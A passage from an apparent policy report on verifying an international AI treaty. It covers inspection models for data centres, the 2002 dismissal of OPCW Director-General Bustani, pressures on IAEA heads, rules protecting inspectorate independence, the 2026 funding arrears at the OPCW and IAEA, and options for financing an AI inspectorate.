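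The proposal's claim that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily only partly answers the espionage objection. A spy may get some secrets after years of effort and at the risk of arrest, while an inspector would be entitled to read most of them from the first day. The country with the better methods would also lose more from the exchange. A limit on training would reduce what a rival could do with stolen methods, but better methods would still let it build a more capable model within the limit.

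*AI Frontiers* cites American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads as a precedent. But the inspectors at Votkinsk could learn a missile's length without learning how to build one, because they were kept outside the factory's walls. For AI, a closer equivalent to Votkinsk would be for both sides to watch the gates of data centres for chips going in or out, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They think this would be feasible within two years, and that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

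Without cameras, the gates would need a lot of people. Keeping four inspectors on duty at a site around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each. If each country had 30 sites, each side would need about 500 inspectors abroad, plus escorts at home for the other side's 500.

### Three ways to combine rivals and neutrals

Inspectors need deeper access to a site to check training records or code, and who employs the inspectors matters more for those checks. The table uses a Chinese site as the example.

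| | Mutual inspection | Mixed team under a neutral leader | Neutral body that sends both sides its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the site | American officials | Americans and people from third countries | People from third countries |
| What Washington learns | Whatever its inspectors see | The findings, and whether the Americans agree with them | The same measurements as Beijing |
| Why Washington might believe a clean report | Its own people looked | Americans took part | Its own analysts can check the data |
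| Main weakness | Spying, and a halt if relations break down | Americans may secretly report more to Washington | Few qualified people, and data that may reveal secrets |

A mixed team makes the best use of scarce experts. In the earlier example, a neutral body that excluded Americans and Chinese would have only four specialists who could reconstruct a training run. Mixed teams could also send the American specialists to China and the Chinese specialists to the United States. The leader would decide what went into the report, but the other members could record a dissent. The treaty would have to forbid members from telling their governments anything beyond the report and recorded dissents, and no one could fully enforce that ban.

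The monitoring network of the nuclear test-ban treaty is a precedent for a neutral body that shares its data. The network sends its measurements to member states so that their own scientists can analyse them. A similar body for AI would also keep any one government from controlling the data, as one did at UNSCOM. But training records reveal far more about a company than seismic readings reveal about a country, so the body could freely share counts of chips and hours of use but would have to keep code at the site.

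Washington and Beijing could therefore use different inspectors for different jobs. Their own officials could watch the gates, where they would learn little worth stealing, while a neutral body ran the meters and sent both capitals the same readings. If the readings did not match a company's records, a mixed team could examine the code. Inspectors from third countries could join these visits, much as the IAEA joins ABACC's, so that a finding against either power would not rest only on the other's word.

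## The removal of José Bustani and the independence of inspectorate heads

Like a mixed team, a standing inspectorate needs a neutral leader, but a government that dislikes the inspectorate's findings may try to replace that leader. In April 2002 the OPCW's members, at the urging of the United States, dismissed their first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term was due to end. A tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but Bustani never returned to the post.

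### The American charges and Bustani's reply

The OPCW's members appointed Bustani in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year early, they gave him a second term by acclamation, with American support. A year later an American delegate publicly thanked him for his "tireless work", as Bustani reminded US Secretary of State Colin Powell in a letter the OPCW circulated.

The United States began trying to remove Bustani in late January 2002. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea first approached Brazil, presumably hoping that his own government would recall him quietly. When that failed, on 28 February the American ambassador asked him to resign, and he refused.

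The charges were mostly about money and management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the US representative, Donald Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of deficit spending in 2000, poor financial management afterwards, arbitrary treatment of staff and disdain for the Executive Council. According to Brugger, an American paper also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him. An American official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. The OPCW was then carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections.

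Bustani replied in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002) that members had underfunded the organisation for three years, that the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the 2001 accounts, and that his critics had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry. Mahley conceded that Bustani was not solely to blame for the financial trouble, and the United States was behind with its dues. This doesn't prove that Bustani managed the OPCW well, since an audit can pass accounts that record unwise spending, but an inquiry was the obvious way to find out whether he had. The Acronym Institute's *New OPCW Director-General* reports that many states and observers considered the American claims largely unsubstantiated.

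Bustani's list of the initiatives for which he was under attack began with his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have obliged Iraq to declare any chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors. He also said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country, and that one member had tried to force him to hand over a copy of every inspection report.

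Washington had a reasonable objection to the Iraqi plan. The convention would have let Iraq refuse individual inspectors, a right the UN Security Council had denied it, and the United States complained in its paper that Bustani was trying to impose the convention's limits on the Council's work. But Iraq had kept UN weapons inspectors out since 1998, so even limited inspections might have been an improvement. They could also have complicated the case for the war that began eleven months after Bustani's removal. Iraq was among the written charges against him, so it clearly mattered to Washington, but whether it mattered more than his management is uncertain.

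Mahley also accused Bustani of offering a private deal. On 5 April, Bustani had written to foreign ministers to defend the independence of his office. Mahley said that on the same day the United States received a document offering, on Bustani's behalf, to replace his deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States". In a second statement in the OPCW's records, Bustani said that neither he nor his personal staff knew of any such document. If he did make the offer, he was willing to let the United States choose his deputy, which would have reduced the independence he was defending.

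### How 48 votes out of 145 were enough

The United States first asked the 41-member Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the whole council, and failed in March with 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002).

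Most of the 48 countries that voted to remove Bustani were European countries and other American allies, but India also voted for removal. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, and France abstained. A British minister told Parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of council members (Hansard, 2002). That was true, but those members were a minority of the council.

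The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) reproduces the legal adviser's opinion from March that members could not dismiss a Director-General during a term, because the convention provides only for appointment and renewal. The adviser worked for Bustani, but was right that the convention contained no procedure for dismissal. The Conference therefore applied its usual rule for important questions, which requires two-thirds of votes cast, not counting abstentions. The table applies other possible rules to the same votes.

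| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed | Votes in favour in 2002 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the rule used) | 37 of 55 | 48 | Dismissed |
| Majority of all members | 73 of 145 | 48 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | 48 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of the Executive Council must first recommend it | 28 of 41 | 17 | Stays |

Some states might have voted differently if abstaining had had the same effect as voting against Bustani's dismissal. Under the rule the Conference used, he would have kept his post only if at least 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against dismissing him. Appointing a Director-General was also harder than removing one, because an appointment requires the council's recommendation and the dismissal went ahead without it.

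Concern about the OPCW's budget may explain some of the votes and abstentions. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani said that the US share for the year was €12 million and that the country had already paid half of it. He asked members whether €6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence. Brugger mentions speculation that some countries supported the motion because they wanted to protect the budget, but none appears to have admitted it.

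Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had reportedly tried to remove, was in charge until members appointed the Argentine diplomat Rogelio Pfirter in July. Pfirter received a second term in 2006.

### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because a Director-General was not a member of staff and the dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It reasoned that the convention gives the Director-General the same duty of independence as other staff, and that dismissing an international civil servant is an administrative act even when the motives are political.

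The judges accepted that members had called the special session correctly and that the Conference had broad powers. But they found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, extremely vague. They argued that if the body that appoints a head could also dismiss that person at will, international officials would be exposed to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only if the accused could first defend themselves properly before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American charges before the vote, but only to the governments that would vote on his dismissal.

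The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary and most allowances up to May 2005, minus what it had paid him when he left. He had also asked for €1 million for the distress the dismissal caused, which he intended to donate to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The judges awarded him €50,000, plus €5,000 in costs.

The judges did not reinstate Bustani, because he had not asked them to. By then Pfirter had been in office for almost a year, so reinstating him would have meant removing another head mid-term. The judges did not rule on whether the American threat over dues had made the dismissal an abuse of power, since they had already found it unlawful on other grounds.

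The judgment is a useful precedent for later heads, but it does little to deter states from seeking to remove them. The OPCW paid the damages from money that all its members provide, so even Brazil, which had opposed the dismissal, contributed. The United States, which had wanted the change of leadership, bore only about a fifth of the cost.

### ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi at the IAEA

The IAEA has never dismissed a Director General, but governments have put pressure on its heads in other ways. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led it from 1997 to 2009, told the Security Council in March 2003 that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, which undermined part of the American case for war. The Bush administration later opposed a third term for him, arguing that two terms were enough for the head of any international body.

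In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to remove him. Officials who had read the intercepts told the newspaper that the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. No rival candidate came forward, the administration eventually dropped its opposition, and the IAEA's board reappointed him in June 2005.

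His successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, was instead suspected of favoring the United States. He won the post in July 2009 with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. That October, the American mission in Vienna reported in a cable that he was firmly on the American side on every important strategic question, including senior appointments and Iran. The cable became public through WikiLeaks in 2010.

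The cable is the Americans' account of private conversations, and a new head may flatter the agency's largest contributor without meaning all of it. Amano's later reports did not always suit Washington. In 2011 he published detailed allegations about Iranian weapons research, which helped the American case for sanctions, but after President Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018, Amano went on reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. The cable still harmed the agency, because Iran could quote it to dispute any finding it disliked.

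Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who has led the International Atomic Energy Agency since December 2019, has faced threats to his life. After he reported on Iran's past undeclared activities, the agency's board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials then accused Grossi of helping to bring about the attack, and a hard-line Tehran newspaper called for his execution as an Israeli agent. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats. Grossi had also said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was working for Israel.

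Grossi is also a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General, and has stayed at the IAEA during the campaign, though his chances look poor. A candidate needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In that poll, on 30 November 2026, seven members encouraged Grossi and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged him. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council had not chosen anyone by 4 December and that most diplomats were focusing on two other candidates.

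During the campaign, Grossi has had to report on Iranian sites that the United States bombed and on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies. The United States and Russia can each veto his candidacy. There is no evidence that he changed a finding to win their votes, and the three negative votes suggest that he has not pleased everyone. But any government that dislikes one of his reports can now dismiss it as part of his campaign.

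### What makes a head independent

ElBaradei's reputation for defying Washington and Amano's for obliging it both depend partly on who is judging. The rules that apply to a head are easier to examine: who proposes candidates, how many votes it takes to appoint or remove a head, what grounds justify removal, whether a head can seek another term, and whether a court can review a dismissal. The OPCW and the IAEA have similar rules on most of these points.

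| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | Governments | Governments |
| Who appoints | All members, on the Executive Council's recommendation | The 35-state board, with the approval of all members |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of the whole council, then two-thirds of votes for and against in the Conference | Two-thirds of votes for and against on the board |
| Term | Four years, renewable once | Four years, with no limit on renewals |
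| Grounds for removal | None in the convention | None in the statute |
| Court review | The tribunal that heard Bustani's case | The same tribunal, though no IAEA head has used it |

Controls on senior appointments are also useful, since a head can trade these posts for support. Both the document that Mahley attributed to Bustani and the cable about Amano concerned senior appointments. Bustani also said he had to resist political pressure when he first chose his team. An inspectorate could reduce such bargaining by having a panel shortlist candidates for each senior post and by publishing the head's reasons for choosing anyone not on the shortlist.

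A head who can publish findings without permission is harder to silence. The IAEA's safeguards reports go to the board, which decides whether to release them, although the press usually obtains the important ones within hours. An AI inspectorate could not safely publish details about a model, but its head could have the right to publish a one-page conclusion on whether each state had kept its commitments. Governments would then gain less by replacing the head just before a report was due.

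The OPCW's high threshold for appointing a Director-General pushes its members towards candidates whom nobody strongly opposes. In 2025 eleven people competed for the post. The Executive Council held ten straw polls before it agreed on the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025), whose ambassador chaired the council. The Conference appointed her that November without objections, China Daily reported, and she began a four-year term on 25 July 2026.

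Dallafior starts with an advantage because no group of states voted against her, but Bustani's second term also began by acclamation. The process may also favour cautious candidates, since someone with a record of confronting large states would probably have drawn an objection. The same number of polls has not produced a UN Secretary-General, perhaps because any one of five countries can block a candidate.

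### Testing three ways to protect a head

The simplest reform is a single long term, perhaps of seven or eight years. A head who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the states that decide on reappointment. This would have spared ElBaradei the dispute over his third term, though an eight-year limit would have made him leave in 2005, when Washington wanted him to go. It would not have helped Bustani, who was already in his last permitted term. Washington could not threaten to block his reappointment, so it sought his dismissal instead. A longer term could make attempts at dismissal more likely, because a government that falls out with a head in the second year of an eight-year term would otherwise have to wait six more years.

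A single term also does not change how the head is first appointed. Amano needed every one of his 23 votes, and candidates in that position have good reason to make promises. They may feel less bound by those promises if they never need the same votes again, which is probably the best argument for a single term.

A second proposal is to allow removal only for cause, such as corruption, serious neglect of duty or taking instructions from a government. An independent panel would hear the case, as the tribunal thought necessary, before members could vote. Under this rule, Washington would have had to prove its charges against Bustani. Overspending alone would probably not have justified his removal, but his alleged offer to appoint a deputy of Washington's choosing could have, if the panel found that he had made it.

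This rule gives governments a reason to look for misconduct, and intelligence services are good at finding embarrassing material. According to the Post, the United States was listening to ElBaradei's calls to find such material. A panel should therefore require the original evidence and give the head a chance to answer it. It should also disregard conduct that is merely embarrassing, such as a friendly conversation with a state under inspection.

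Speed is just as important. The tribunal gave its judgment almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal, when his successor was well established. An AI treaty could give a court 90 days to decide an appeal and allow only an acting head until then. A head who won would be reinstated automatically unless they declined. The acting head should also have no stake in the result. In 2002 the acting job went to the deputy whose dispute with Bustani had contributed to the crisis.

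The third proposal, a bar on seeking other office, fits Grossi's case best. Under a strict version, he would have had to leave the IAEA before becoming a candidate for Secretary-General, or wait until some time after his term. The rule would discourage some ambitious and capable people from applying. It would also be hard to enforce against private promises, since a government can offer a post as ambassador or minister and keep it secret until the term ends.

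Many heads are diplomats who may want to return to their own country's service, so a ban on all later government jobs would rule out many candidates. However, the approach to Brazil over Bustani suggests that a home government can offer a head another post in return for a quiet resignation. A developer could also offer the head of an AI inspectorate a job worth many times an international salary. Former heads should therefore be barred from working for frontier developers and their large investors for perhaps three years, and the inspectorate would probably have to pay them during that time.

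### Whether a protected head would be accountable

Mahley argued that Bustani did not consider himself accountable to the member states, individually or as a group. *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002), from the day after the dismissal, describes the OPCW as a hierarchy in which the Director-General's secretariat works under the Conference and the Executive Council. The complaint about accountability has some force, because governments answer to voters or at least to other people in power, while the head of an inspectorate could wrongly accuse one of them of breaking a treaty and keep the job.

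Protection from dismissal would still leave members with a good deal of control. They would set the budget, decide what the treaty requires, appoint the auditors and choose a new head when the term ended. They could also reject a finding after their own experts had checked the data. They would lose only the power to dismiss the head for reaching it. A government accused of a violation has an obvious interest in removing the head, which is a good reason not to give it a decisive say in the matter.

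An honest head who manages badly is harder to deal with. If members can remove a head only for misconduct, they might have to put up with years of missed inspections and unhappy staff. They could let a two-thirds majority transfer control of the budget and administration to a deputy after a critical independent audit. The head would still choose inspectors and sign the reports. The deputy could interfere with inspections by refusing to pay for travel, so the treaty would have to set aside inspection money that only the head could spend. This arrangement would have answered most of Washington's stated complaints about Bustani without removing him.

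A head who has done nothing wrong may still lose the trust of so many states that the inspectorate can no longer work. An AI treaty could allow removal without cause in that case, but with a much higher voting threshold than the OPCW used. For example, an inspectorate with 40 members might require 27 votes in favour, including those of both the United States and China. Neither power could remove a head who had accused it of cheating unless the other agreed. If the inspectorate caught both cheating and they joined forces to remove its head, the need for 25 other votes would offer some protection.

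Giving both countries a veto over appointments would be riskier. Either could leave the post empty and then argue that nobody had authority to approve an inspection. The UN has not said what will happen if the post of Secretary-General falls vacant on 1 January 2027. An AI treaty should name a deputy who takes over automatically with full powers, and let members fill the post by a two-thirds vote if the two countries cannot agree within six months.

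Even under these rules, a large contributor could threaten to withhold its funding, the threat Bustani faced over €6 million, because a state can stop paying without winning a vote.

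## The unpaid dues of 2026 and the financing of inspection bodies

By late November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the OPCW might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior put the unpaid dues at about €20 million. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), she said that unless money arrived soon, all branches of the secretariat would suspend operations from 1 December while she assessed the situation and revised the plans for 2027.

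The American share for 2026 was €17.6 million. Even if the United States had paid none of it, other members must have owed at least €2.4 million. A year earlier, 32 of the 193 members were already in arrears.

The IAEA also had a cash crisis in the summer of 2026. Grossi had told the board in November 2025 that late dues had left the agency seriously short of cash, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In June 2026 he told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

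Carlson and Tilemann (2026) report in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that Grossi also warned that the agency might not be able to meet its legal obligations. They blame late payment by the United States and China, which together are supposed to provide about 45% of the budget. The agency evidently received some money, because its inspectors were still visiting Iran's Bushehr plant in the autumn, but Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as continuing in September.

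The Trump administration has cut funding to many UN bodies, so the American arrears do not look like punishment for a particular finding, unlike the threat over dues in 2002. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department itself had identified the two agencies as directly advancing American national security. An inspectorate can therefore lose funding for reasons that have little to do with its work.

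The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO), also in Vienna, depends on many of the same payers. Its annual budget has recently been roughly $130 million. In 2001 the United States announced that it would keep paying for the organisation's monitoring stations but not for its preparations for on-site inspections. A large payer can therefore withhold money from one kind of verification while still paying most of its bill.

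### From the UN scale to a bill

The OPCW and the IAEA both base their members' dues on the UN's scale of assessments. The UN works out each country's share mainly from its national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries. No country's share is more than 22% or less than 0.001%.

A few UN members have not joined the OPCW, so the UN shares of OPCW members add up to only 99.2%. The OPCW makes up the difference by raising most shares by about 1%, but it leaves the United States at 22% and about 30 of the smallest contributors at the minimum. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) gives the results. China's share rises from 20.004% to 20.2% (20.004 × 1.0102). Members owed €80.0 million in total, of which China owed €16.2 million. Syria owed €4,850, although its weapons programme has taken up much of the OPCW's time.

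The IAEA charges the United States 25% and reduces most other shares by about 4%, according to its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). It bills members separately for safeguards, and since 2006 it has been phasing out the reduced rate that many states paid for them. At the basic rates, the 2026 bill is about €110 million for the United States and about €84 million for China.

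An AI agreement would probably have fewer members, which would make it depend even more on the United States and China. If these two shared the cost with Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and India in proportion to their UN rates, the United States would pay 31% and China 28%. Such a small group could not keep the 22% ceiling on a member's share unless the other eight paid much more than the size of their economies would justify.

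### What inspections cost

The table uses the 2026 budgets of the OPCW (2025) and the IAEA. The costs per inspector assume 100 inspectors at the OPCW and 275 at the IAEA.

| | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | €82.9 million | €442.1 million |
| Verification | €33.2 million | €171.4 million |
| Verification cost per inspector | about €330,000 | about €620,000 |
| Verification cost per inspection or field activity | up to €158,000 | about €57,000 |

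Verification takes about 40% of the money at both the OPCW and the IAEA. The OPCW also spends much of its budget on administration and on helping members, while the IAEA has large programmes on nuclear power, medicine and farming.

The costs per inspection are much less comparable. The OPCW figure is all verification spending divided by the 210 industry inspections planned for the year, but that spending also covers other work, such as evaluating declarations, so the real cost of an industry inspection must be lower. The IAEA's 3,000 or so field activities include short visits, and its costs include laboratories, cameras and analysts. The IAEA's higher cost per inspector is consistent with its larger support staff.

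Neither figure includes a share of general administration. The OPCW's whole budget comes to about €830,000 per inspector, which is a better guide for anyone starting an organisation from nothing.

### Why a missing quarter can stop the work

Salaries and staff benefits take 74% of the IAEA's operating budget. If a quarter of that budget went unpaid, the agency would be €109 million short, which is nearly as much as the roughly €112 million it spends on everything other than staff, including €18 million on travel. An organisation in that position can keep paying its inspectors for a while but can hardly send them anywhere. This is probably why Dallafior planned to suspend operations before cutting staff.

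Frozen budgets leave less room to absorb such shocks. The IAEA's secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, which would have let the budget rise with prices. Members agreed only to zero nominal growth, which keeps the number of euros the same while inflation reduces what they buy. With an expected price adjustment of 3.8% a year, the budget will be about €17 million below the secretariat's proposal in the first year and €34 million below it in the second.

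Carlson and Tilemann trace these policies to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large, mostly Western contributors that began pressing for zero real growth across the UN system in the 1980s. The United States supported zero nominal growth for the OPCW's 2026–2027 budget in its *Statement at the One Hundred and Tenth Session of the Executive Council*.

A freeze forces managers to look for savings, but the €4.4 million the IAEA found for the two years was less than a tenth of what it lost to the freeze. The losses also accumulate, and at 2% inflation, ten years without an increase reduce a budget's purchasing power by 18%. The Trench's *OPCW* reports that in 2021 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told members that a decade of such losses had made it impossible to maintain the organisation's activities. Members voted by 102 to 12 for a budget with a limited adjustment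 for inflation.

Working capital funds are supposed to let organisations pay salaries before dues arrive. The OPCW's target for its fund is €8–9 million, enough for five or six weeks. The IAEA's secretariat wants to raise its fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. The EU supports this in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), but members have yet to settle the details.

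Such funds work well when many small payers are a few weeks late. They are far too small to replace the annual dues of the United States, which are about twice the OPCW's fund and three times the one the IAEA proposes. The organisation also has to refill the fund from dues, so a fund emptied in one bad year may still be empty the next.

Dues can also arrive after the year they were meant to fund. At the OPCW, late dues and other money left over from the 2023 budget came to €3.4 million, which its accounts call a "cash surplus". Members later moved about half of it to a fund for cybersecurity and building security. By the time the late dues arrived, the OPCW could not go back and carry out an inspection it had cancelled in 2023.

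### The lost vote

The main penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights. At the UN, the OPCW and the IAEA, a member generally loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. Before facing this penalty, the United States could therefore owe the OPCW almost €35 million, or the IAEA almost €220 million, which is half the IAEA's annual budget.

The penalty does have some effect. In September 2026 the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget, enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). It still owed $1.3 billion. An American official had said in August that payments would depend on continued UN reform, so Washington was using the debt as leverage while staying under the limit.

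Carlson and Tilemann think the rule has so far deterred prolonged default at the IAEA. But a state can stay just below two years of arrears indefinitely. With that much debt, it has to pay about a full year's dues each year to keep its vote, so the organisation's income recovers. The organisation still never gets back the two years' dues it went without, and it has to operate with no reserve.

A vote also matters less to a large contributor than to a small one. These organisations decide much of their business by consensus, and the United States has influence through its experts, laboratories and intelligence whether or not it votes. If it lost its vote, the other members would have one less thing to offer in return for payment.

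A shorter limit would help a little. The test-ban organisation suspends a state's vote after one year. A state determined to withhold money could still do so for that year, which is longer than any of the working capital funds can last.

### What donors buy

Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. In 2026 the regular budget does not cover €40 million of the IAEA verification department's planned operating work, about 19% of its total operating needs. Nuclear security, which deals with theft and sabotage, depends far more on donors. The regular budget provides €7 million for it, and the agency needs another €43 million.

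The OPCW's Syria mission also relies mainly on donors. When members approved the 2026 budget, they decided that voluntary contributions should pay for most of the mission for as long as that was sustainable, and added €438,000 of surplus from earlier years. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The halt came when inspectors could have used the money best, because Syria had finally begun to cooperate.

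Donors can influence an inspection agency by choosing what to fund, without asking anyone to change a finding. They can pay for satellite images of a rival and leave the agency without money to examine an ally. Carlson and Tilemann describe how some governments insisted on tight regular budgets and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long funded the IAEA this way, and China has become a significant donor.

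An AI inspectorate would have good reason to accept some voluntary contributions. The OPCW could not have planned in 2023 for the change of government in Syria, and negotiating new dues with 193 members would have taken too long. An AI inspectorate could use voluntary contributions for training, equipment and emergencies, but pay for its routine inspections from other sources. Donors could also pay into a common fund and let the head of the inspectorate choose the projects, though many would probably then give less.

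### How Iraq paid for its own inspectors

The Security Council made Iraq liable for the full cost of its disarmament in 1991, but Iraq refused for years to sell oil on the Council's terms. UNSCOM relied instead on cash from governments, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and on staff, aircraft and equipment that other states lent. In October 1992 the Council told governments that held frozen Iraqi oil money to transfer it to a UN account, and UNSCOM drew on that account too.

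The money from Iraq's assets reduced the need for donations, but it did not make UNSCOM independent. Governments still paid the salaries of most inspectors, and two of the cash donors were neighbours of Iraq with an interest in keeping it disarmed.

Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision in December 1996. Buyers paid into a UN account, and the Security Council set aside 0.8% of the proceeds for weapons inspections. UNMOVIC inherited this arrangement. If Iraq sold $10 billion of oil in a year, the inspectors' share was $80 million, and no parliament had to approve it.

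UNMOVIC continued to receive income while Iraq kept its inspectors out, and this money paid for the training and the roster that let it start inspections quickly in 2002. The oil programme ended after the invasion, but UNMOVIC operated on its savings until the Security Council closed it in June 2007. The United States had little use for UNMOVIC in those last years but could not end it by withholding dues.

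This worked because the UN controlled the proceeds of Iraq's oil. Iraq could still cut the inspectors' income by stopping its exports, as it did for a month in 2002, but it would lose a hundred times as much as they did. No international body has comparable control over American or Chinese revenue.

Charging the inspected state is much less reliable without such control. States that possess chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for checking their storage and destruction. The organisation expected only about €248,000 from this in 2026, because all the declared stockpiles have been destroyed. Some members were also behind with their payments. The IAEA expected to recover €1.5 million under certain safeguards agreements, less than 1% of what it spends on verification.

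### Who could cut off an AI inspectorate

The options below assume a budget of €100 million a year, a round figure chosen only to compare them.

| Source of money | Who could stop it | What a payer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual dues from states | Any large member | Leverage over the budget and the choice of head |
| Levy on chip sales | The governments that collect it | Leverage, greatest for the chipmakers' home countries |
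| Charge on computing | Data-centre operators, or governments that protect them | Savings from under-reporting |
| Fees from developers | A few companies, or governments that excuse them | Softer treatment, if the inspectorate fears losing the fee |
| Endowment | Countries where the money is held | Little after the first payment |
| Dues paid in advance | Any large member, but only after a delay | Some leverage, with less urgency |

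A levy of 0.05% on chip sales would raise the inspectorate's whole budget if members taxed €200 billion of sales a year. Inspectors could also compare the tax records with the chips that data centres declare. But American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. If they made 80% of taxable sales and the US government collected the levy from them, 80% of the inspectorate's income would pass through one government, compared with 22% of the OPCW's dues. Collecting the levy where the chips are made would give Taiwan control over much of that income, which China would be very unlikely to accept.

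Buyers could instead pay the inspectorate when they register their chips, which would spread the payments among more countries. The income would still fall in a slump, or when an agreement to limit chips began to work. By then the inspectorate might need more money, because it would have to search harder for unregistered chips.

A charge on computing would give a steadier income. In the earlier example, the United States and China each have 30 sites. If each site runs 10,000 chips around the clock, the 60 sites use about 5.3 billion chip-hours a year. A charge of two cents per chip-hour would cover the budget, a small addition to the few dollars an hour that an advanced chip costs to rent. Operators could save a little by underreporting their hours, but inspectors would already be checking those figures through compute accounting.

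Fees from developers would again make the inspectorate depend on large payers. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide 20% of the budget, almost the same share as the United States provides at the OPCW. Companies can usually replace the financial auditors they pay, but a developer could not replace the inspectorate, which removes one source of pressure. The fee should depend on the developer's size and not on the number of visits. Otherwise a developer could accuse inspectors of coming back for the money, and a manager short of funds might be tempted to order extra visits.

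The endowment offers the best protection once it exists. If the inspectorate spent 3% a year, it would need an endowment of about €3.3 billion, or 40 years of the OPCW's budget. That is a lot for foreign ministries but modest beside the cost of the data centres under inspection. The frozen Iraqi assets show that governments can seize money held in their banks, so the inspectorate would have to spread its investments over several countries and currencies. Raising the money is the larger obstacle, because governments would have to make their largest payment and give up their future leverage at the same time.

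Payment in advance seems the most practical option. A treaty could require every member to deposit two years' dues before it gained any rights, and to top up the deposit annually. If the United States paid 31% of the budget, its deposit would be €62 million. If it then stopped paying, the deposit could cover its share for two years. A member would lose its vote when its deposit fell below one year's dues, while the inspectorate still had money to cover that member's share. Under the existing rules, members lose their vote after two years without paying.

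Legislatures that approve spending one year at a time may object to this, and a member leaving the treaty would want its deposit back. The treaty could delay any refund until inspectors had made a final visit. The charge on computing could then pay for growth, so a failure to collect it would not stop routine inspections.

Withholding information would be a stronger penalty, because Washington and Beijing would each value measurements from the other's data centres more than a vote. A member that fell a year behind on its dues could lose access to the detailed data but still receive a yes-or-no conclusion on whether each state had complied. But a government that knew less about its rival would trust the agreement less and might leave it.

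The treaty should also specify what happens when the inspectorate runs short of money. At the OPCW, American arrears have mostly put work in other countries at risk. In an AI agreement, the largest payers would also have the most sites to inspect, so a government that wanted to hide a training run could try to prevent inspections by withholding its dues. Inspectors should visit the debtor's sites first and cut visits elsewhere. Members that had paid would then get fewer visits, so the debtor would learn less about its rivals.

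These rules also matter to the people the inspectorate wants to hire. During an earlier shortage at the IAEA, in 2023, Grossi told the board that it was hard to plan without knowing whether he could pay salaries a month later, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Many nuclear inspectors would probably wait for such a crisis to pass, but a specialist in training frontier models could find another job within days.

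## Recruiting people who can examine frontier AI

Even with reliable funding, an inspectorate would have to compete with the companies it inspects for the few people who have run a large training job. It could much more easily hire people to count chips or audit shipping records.

### The jobs and who does them now

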